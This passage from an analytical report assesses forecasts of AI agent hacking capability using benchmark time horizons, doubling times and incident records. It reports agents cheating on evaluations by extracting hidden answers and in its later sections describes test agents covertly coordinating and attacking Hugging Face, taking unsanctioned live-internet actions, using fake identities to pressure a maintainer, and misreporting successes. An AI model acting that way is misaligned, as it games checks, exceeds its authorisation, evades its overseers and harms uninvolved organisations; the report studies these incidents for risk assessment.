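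The larger budget may not explain all of the rise to 10.5 hours. According to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model kept its earlier successes, and some of the second attempts might have succeeded on the old budget too. Repeated attempts by one model mostly end the same way, so the larger budget probably explains most of the rise, but confirming that would take a full re-run.

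Better software around the model has a similar effect. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, working inside a purpose-built agent raised GPT-5's horizon from 0.56 to 1.44 hours and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. Early scores may be too low for the same reason. In June 2025, Sean Peters put the best models' 50 per cent horizon for hacking at six minutes. He later wrote in Peters (2025), *extending cyber task horizons*, that one of the study's limitations was giving the models a single attempt at each task. Some of the apparent rise from six minutes to three hours therefore comes from better testing.

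### Three scores for one model

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering tasks, with some in machine learning and cybersecurity, and it is running out of tasks that are long enough. When METR added its result for an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June METR (2026) had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways.

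| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest score is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

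METR's usual rule makes sense for customers, who want the work done within the rules. It is less suitable for judging Amodei's forecast, which concerns agents that ignore rules, because it counts breaking out of a task to find the answers as a failure, even though a rogue agent could use that skill. But the highest score overstates ability, because a model that copies the answer to a week-long task has not shown that it can do a week's work, and a live target contains no answer to copy. The cheating is better evidence of the model's inclination to break rules than of its ability. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most defensible of the three, but its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the model's hacking skill may be greater than the score suggests.

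These scores are also getting old. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's chart ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026. None of the results above covers Astra, the model for which OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in August. As of December 2026, these scores are best treated as a minimum for what the strongest agents can do under similar conditions.

### The statistical critique

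An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the first is much easier.

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible function of it, fitted to the results of 26 models. The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Once a model becomes just good enough for the 3-minute tasks, a little more ability lets it manage the 25-minute tasks too, and its horizon rises sharply.

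They tested the new curve on families of tasks left out of the fitting, to check that it was not just fitting noise. It did better than a straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy they used, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to be certain.

The critique barely affects the current scores. The flat stretch affects models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's underlying ability without converting it into human time, and the results, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Projections of that growth still need care with the early part of the record, where a given multiple in horizon reflected a smaller gain in ability.

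The lack of data on very long tasks is a more serious problem for the forecast. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line after that. If it flattens out again, an agent that can do a day's work may soon be able to do a month's, but if it steepens, the agent may be stuck at a day's work for a long time. Holding a botnet against defenders for 30 days is well outside the range of the data, so either is possible. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that the tasks resemble real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next, so the new curve does not address doubts about either assumption.

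### Work other than hacking

Agents running a botnet would need more than hacking skills. They might have to open accounts, rent servers, pay bills or persuade people to help, and time horizons measured on hacking or software tasks are of little use in predicting how well they would do these things. METR found that horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when its testers judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

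Clark summarises a much broader MIT study of 3,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, which used 17,000 evaluations by people who do those jobs. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a week. Although this sounds far better than any of the hacking scores, success depended surprisingly little on task length, so the models succeeded 70 per cent of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

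This makes the 50 per cent horizon a poor guide to unattended office work. If a week is 40 working hours, a logistic curve through those two points has a β of only about 0.16 and would reach 80 per cent success at a task length of about six minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two rounded figures, but it shows how a model can have a horizon of a week and still make mistakes in short, routine jobs. The study also covered only work that consists at least partly of text. Navigating unfamiliar websites and programs is a different skill, and agents could be better or worse at it.

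Mythos Preview's results are similarly uneven. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW had ten experts test it, and they rated it good or excellent at detecting vulnerabilities. They rated it only "mediocre" at judging whether a command was safe to run, with the comment "technically right, practically wrong". An agent that misjudges its own commands may well be detected or break the machine it is trying to control, especially if no person is there to correct it.

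## Projecting capability six to twelve months ahead

Test scores describe agents that already exist, while Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027. To bridge the gap, forecasters usually assume that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. The projected horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time, meaning the number of months the horizon takes to double. An agent with a horizon of 3 hours and a doubling time of 4 months would go through one and a half doublings in 6 months and reach 3 × 2^1.5, or about 8.5 hours.

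| Doubling time | Origin | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | AISI's refit of METR's software results, May 2026 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | METR, software tasks, models since 2024 | 4.2 times | 17 times |

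Over six months, the fastest of these trends gives two and a half times as much growth as the slowest. Uncertainty about the starting value can easily be larger than that. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the top is 13 times the bottom. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours on one token budget and 10.5 hours on a larger one. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, these become 7.5 and 25 hours after half a year. A forecaster who started at 3.1 hours and tried every trend in the table would get between 5 and 13 hours, a narrower range. Over a full year, the same exercise gives 9 to 53 hours, and the choice of trend matters more than the choice of budget.

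The starting value is also out of date. METR's usable series ends with models released in April 2026, 11 months before Amodei's window opens and 17 months before it closes, so a forecast for six months ahead may require extrapolating nearly a year. From April 2026, the slowest trend implies growth of 2.6 times by March 2027 and 4 times by September 2027, while the fastest implies 14 times and more than 50 times.

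### What goes into a doubling time

Forecasters often get different doubling times from the same data because they fit different years. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. METR noted then that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but it had only six data points for that period. Its January 2026 update, which included more long tasks, gave the 89-day doubling time in the table. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. The reasoning is plausible, since a company can't keep multiplying a budget quickly once it is large. METR's own series stops too early to show whether the slowdown has happened.

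Including GPT-4 in the fit cannot fully explain the short doubling times. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grow more easily. But a fit that starts in 2024, and so leaves GPT-4 out, gives a faster trend than one that starts in 2023.

AISI fits its curve only to the most capable model at each date, which leaves few points, so a single model could skew the result. When AISI left out one model at a time and refitted the curve, its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model determines the estimate, but the check could not detect a flaw that affects all the models, such as human timings that are too long on the hardest tasks.

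The choice of success rate changes the projected date more than the growth rate does. The last model in METR's series has a time horizon of 17.4 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. At a doubling time of 4 months, that gap equals about 10 months of progress, so a forecast that does not state its success rate could be off by most of a year.

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task probably makes capability growth look slower than it is for anyone who can pay for more. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. If older models gain little from extra tokens, the trend will be steeper at 100 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI can't measure how much steeper with its current tasks because they are too easy for the newest models.

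Doubling times also vary with the kind of work. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for answers that models give without writing out any reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days across categories. The shortest is about the same as the slowest trend in the table, and the longest is more than 50% longer. These figures are noisy because some categories contain few benchmarks. The study also found that an exponential curve fitted its results more naturally than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. That supports the formula above for one kind of task, but it is little evidence about hacking, where agents reason at length and use tools.

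### How trend forecasts have fared

AI progress in hacking has outpaced AISI's estimates twice in a few months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking capability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

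By a rough calculation, the trend projections were far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Seven months later, an 8-month doubling time would put the horizon at 29 minutes, and a 4.7-month doubling time at 45 minutes. Mythos Preview instead solved every task that takes a human expert between 8 and 12 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best hacking model of its day, so starting from it makes the projections slightly too low, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

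The most explicit published projection comes from economics, not security. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) projected when companies might build software for themselves instead of buying it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons, once for models since 2023 and once for those since 2019, leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours. The fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 102 to 154 days. To see how much the projected dates depended on which models were in the sample, they resampled the models 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and reported the middle 90 per cent of the resulting dates.

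| Task length in human working time | 50% success, trend since 2023 | 50% success, trend since 2019 | 80% success, faster and slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | – |
| A month (167 hours) | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 | September 2028 and August 2030 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | – | – | January 2030 and August 2032 |

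The range of dates for the month-long task spans 10 months, compared with 6 for Amodei's window. Malo and colleagues acknowledge that even this range is too narrow, because it reflects only which models are in the sample, not which tasks METR chose. They call the dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

They also ran a backtest, fitting a trend to old data and comparing it with what happened next. The trend used only the leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All eight later models had longer horizons than it predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, or nearly two extra doublings. If horizons had been doubling every 7 months, as METR first estimated, the typical model arrived about 13 months early. The eight results are not independent, since the models came out during the same surge and a slowdown would have put them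 all below the trend. But the error is in the same direction as AISI's.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the latest surprising result. Zero Energy is a cyber range with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the two models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though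 they still had no login details. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what an agent can do once inside than about breaking in from outside.

Going from no successes to nothing but successes in one generation need not reflect a huge leap in ability. In an attack with 32 steps and no retries, an agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it completes about 72 per cent. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden change in the overall success rate, and taking over many networks involves a very large number of steps. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities, not just extend trends. A forecaster who only updates a doubling time once a year would have missed both the spring and the autumn results.

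### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei's forecast rests on his view that progress has sped up since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. If he is right, even recent doubling times may be too long. When he wrote this in September, there was little public evidence beyond the companies' own statements. The best evidence came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to results for unreleased models, computing data and about fifteen interviews.

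METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, which report on the testing and risks of new models. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's estimate is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for other ways of doing the analysis.

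| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers is most relevant to Amodei's forecast, because the swarm he worries about could come from any company. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

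METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's assessment fits Amodei's claim fairly well for the autumn of 2026 and less well for the year as a whole. The timing also partly supports him. The unreleased models that provide evidence of a faster underlying rate finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. From the public models alone, thezvi notes, a person could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the underlying rate had not changed.

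Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

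Other evidence suggests much less acceleration. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that human volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Humans spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 per cent improvement. But the models predate the summer, and improving something that experts have already optimised is an unusually hard test.

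Naam makes the strongest sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. On real work, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections from benchmarks overstate these lengths 41-fold and 33-fold. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied. He also cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not flatly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, but it makes the 80 per cent attributed to AI harder to accept without the redacted evidence.

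Naam argues persuasively that benchmark horizons are a bad measure of how well agents do messy work, but his figures are less useful for judging growth in hacking skill. Researchers may give better agents vaguer problems, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. Hacking also resembles benchmark tasks more than research does, because an agent can usually tell whether its attempt to get into a system has worked.

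Progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably part of the reason. But a forecaster shouldn't halve a recent doubling time of 4 months to 2 because of METR's report, which compared the past year with the period before October 2025. Doubling the speed of AISI's old 8-month trend gives 4 months, which is about what the newer fits already show, so halving it again would count the same acceleration twice. A further speed-up is possible. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though it was not confident and its view had changed several times. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

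### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI slowed down in the autumn of 2026, but the slowdown was over by December. It had paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and in late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was being released that day.

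A pause of p months changes t to t − p in the formula, so at a doubling time of 4 months, a two-month pause leaves the horizon about 30 per cent shorter than it would have been. This reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting value. It would also apply only to the company that paused, while a forecast about the strongest swarm depends on whoever is ahead.

Shelving a release has even less effect on what agents can do, because the developer still has the model. It only delays access for customers, including malicious ones. In this case the delay was under two months, and the replacement's median cost per successful run on Zero Energy was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement. Cutting off internet access during training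 may prove more important, but it reduces the agents' opportunity to do harm, not their ability.

### When anyone could run such a model

Amodei's dates concern the most capable systems, which currently run on their developers' services. Comparable models that anyone can download come later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag by matching each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months before GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

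If that lag holds, a capability that first appears in a laboratory between March and September 2027 would be available to everyone between July 2027 and April 2028. Most of that period falls after Amodei's window. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open-weight model with similar hacking skill would be due between January and April 2027. If horizons double every 4 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months also puts the best open model's horizon at between a third and a half of the leading model's.

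AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the same caution applies to Astra. Open developers might need longer to copy a sudden advance than a gradual one. Once a model is released, price is unlikely to stop anyone from using it. A long run on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model.

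The lag matters a great deal for criminals and for agents that copy themselves onto other machines. It matters much less if the swarm starts inside a laboratory, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did, because agents there may be using an unreleased model.

### The missing threshold

A growth rate gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level agents must reach. If a takeover of the internet requires a horizon of H*, the wait is

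t = d · log₂(H*/H₀)

Each tenfold increase in H* adds about 3.3 doubling times to the wait. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that is 13 months, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei forecast. At the same rate, his forecast implies that a takeover needs 2.8 to 8 times the horizon that the best agents had in September 2026. He gave no such figure and may not have reasoned this way.

No study seems to have estimated H* for an operation across the internet. AISI says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how its results would apply to defended systems. Zhou and Freeman set a threshold for their narrower claim that small models match GLM-5.2, so readers can check it.

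Without a threshold for the capability a takeover requires, the same trend supports very different answers. If the hard part of a takeover is like a single month-long task that agents must complete with 80 per cent reliability, the fits by Malo and colleagues suggest agents will reach that level in September 2028 at the earliest, a year after Amodei's window closes. If 50 per cent is enough, because a swarm can try again, the faster fit gives September 2027, the last month of the window. If a takeover is mostly very many short break-ins, agents may have had the necessary horizon for some time, in which case something other than skill is holding them back.

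## Checking test results against what agents have done on live systems

If something other than a lack of skill is holding agents back, their record on live systems should help to identify it. That record was limited until July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in security tests had acted against real people or organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

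A test score can overstate or understate how dangerous an agent would be on live systems. AISI's cyber ranges had no defenders and gave agents a foothold. Testers also switch off a model's safety classifiers to measure its full capability, but the public uses the model with them on. These conditions make agents look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. However, testers usually run one agent at a time, with simple tools and a cap on tokens. A real attacker could pay for more tokens and let thousands of agents share what they learn.

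In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI roughly estimated that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products could reduce a model's tendency to tamper with systems outside its task more than a hundredfold during a hacking test. The finding is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in it. Even if it is right, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large number of agents. If 1 agent in 30 would otherwise go out of bounds, 1 in 3,000 still would. A run of 20,000 agents would then include six or seven of them, and one can be enough if it tells the others what it has found.

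### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what its agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

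The attackers were 3.5 per cent of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 1.4 per cent if it launched 50,000. The share was far higher among agents that could communicate. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, though some only briefly. The low figures are a better guide than the high one only when agents cannot influence each other. A thread on the forum LessWrong about the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

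About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its classifiers turned off. OpenAI also let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, and these were more likely to join the message board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone. Scores for single agents would not reflect such gains. Wijk and colleagues also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

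The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the codes they needed, but they believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that they had come to steal the answers, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road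 ahead* (2026) adds that the grader never made the check the agents feared. The agents could have submitted their codes without attacking Hugging Face, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to high-level access across several groups of machines. A week later, agents gained administrator access to a group of research machines at OpenAI.

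The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and OpenAI delayed some of its training. Amodei called the economic damage "minimal", which is fair for the economy as a whole. But the agents had shown they could change Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, so they could probably have done much more harm if doing so had helped them pass the test. The low damage is therefore weak evidence about what agents with a different aim would do.

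### How long detection took

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
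| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents |

Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two days, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

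Neither company can take all the credit for the attack being so short. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Activity had already dropped a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why the agents stopped, but they think something outside the agents' control ended the runs.

Hugging Face is a working company with some good defences, but it was not fully prepared for the attack. The attack came over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.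 The attack therefore shows what agents can do against a company like this, but not how they would fare against a bank or a large cloud provider that was expecting them.

The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not public. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because there was so much text to read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents are fairly reliable, because the researchers could trace well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages to agents whose records they had. The conclusions about the agents' motives depend more on the model's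 summaries.

### How often agents went outside their remit

AISI's incident is easier to turn into a rate because the institute published the number of runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

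In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people being alert. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour.

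| Test | Runs or agents | Outside the remit | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | Live internet, without permission |
| AISI, Mythos 5, July | 43 runs | 9 runs (21%) | Live internet, with permission |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 35 runs | 1 run (3%) | Live internet, with permission |
| AISI, five other models, July | 44 runs | None | Live internet, with permission |
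| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, September | – | 29.2% of runs | Simulation |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, September | – | 6.3% of runs | Simulation |

With 9 runs out of 43, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5 is about 10 to 36 per cent. This interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The five other models had no cases in 44 runs, but their true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent.

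These rates apply only to unusual conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, turned off the developers' classifiers and did not tell the agents what they must not do online. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and that there is no clear sign of it outside testing.

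AISI's September figures come from a full simulation, so no real organisation was at risk. With OpenAI's classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply-chain attack (corrupting software that others install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The increase does not prove that Astra was more inclined to break rules, because a run counted only if the agent completed the attack, and Astra is a much better hacker. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that it is in a simulation. The July runs are hard to interpret for the same reason, because AISI is not sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

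Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Forecasters would need to know how many tests were run before basing a forecast on this count, because three breaches in a hundred tests is a far higher rate than three in a million.

The incidents described so far are known only because someone disclosed them, so there have probably been more. OpenAI's investigators discovered that agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site in May, and AISI is now checking its earlier tests for behaviour it may have missed. But most uneventful runs also go unpublished, and there must be far more of those. The November outages do not add to the number of known incidents.

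In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying operation by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose about 30 targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported false successes, such as obtaining login details that did not work. The attackers used a commercial model against organisations that were not part of a test, so the campaign is better evidence than the summer's incidents of what agents could do under ordinary conditions. Because people directed the campaign, it is not evidence of whether agents would attack anyone unasked.

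### Negligence or misalignment

Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra and security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame the summer's incidents on lax containment and negligence, not on rogue systems. Much of the record supports this view. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and OpenAI agrees some of them could have triggered an earlier response. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

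This was negligence in the strict sense only if a careful company would have acted differently, and the industry has no agreed standard for judging that. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes security advisers who say OpenAI's report doesn't settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt. The word "lax" also understates how hard containment was. OpenAI closed one route in early July, but the day after testing resumed, agents found another through a previously unknown flaw.

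OpenAI's findings about training support Misra's argument that the agents did what they had learned to do. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards by getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. But the agents were not following orders, since ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one way into the target. OpenAI quotes an agent's reasoning during the attack: "This is arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Poor containment made the attack possible, and the agents carried it out because they were misaligned.

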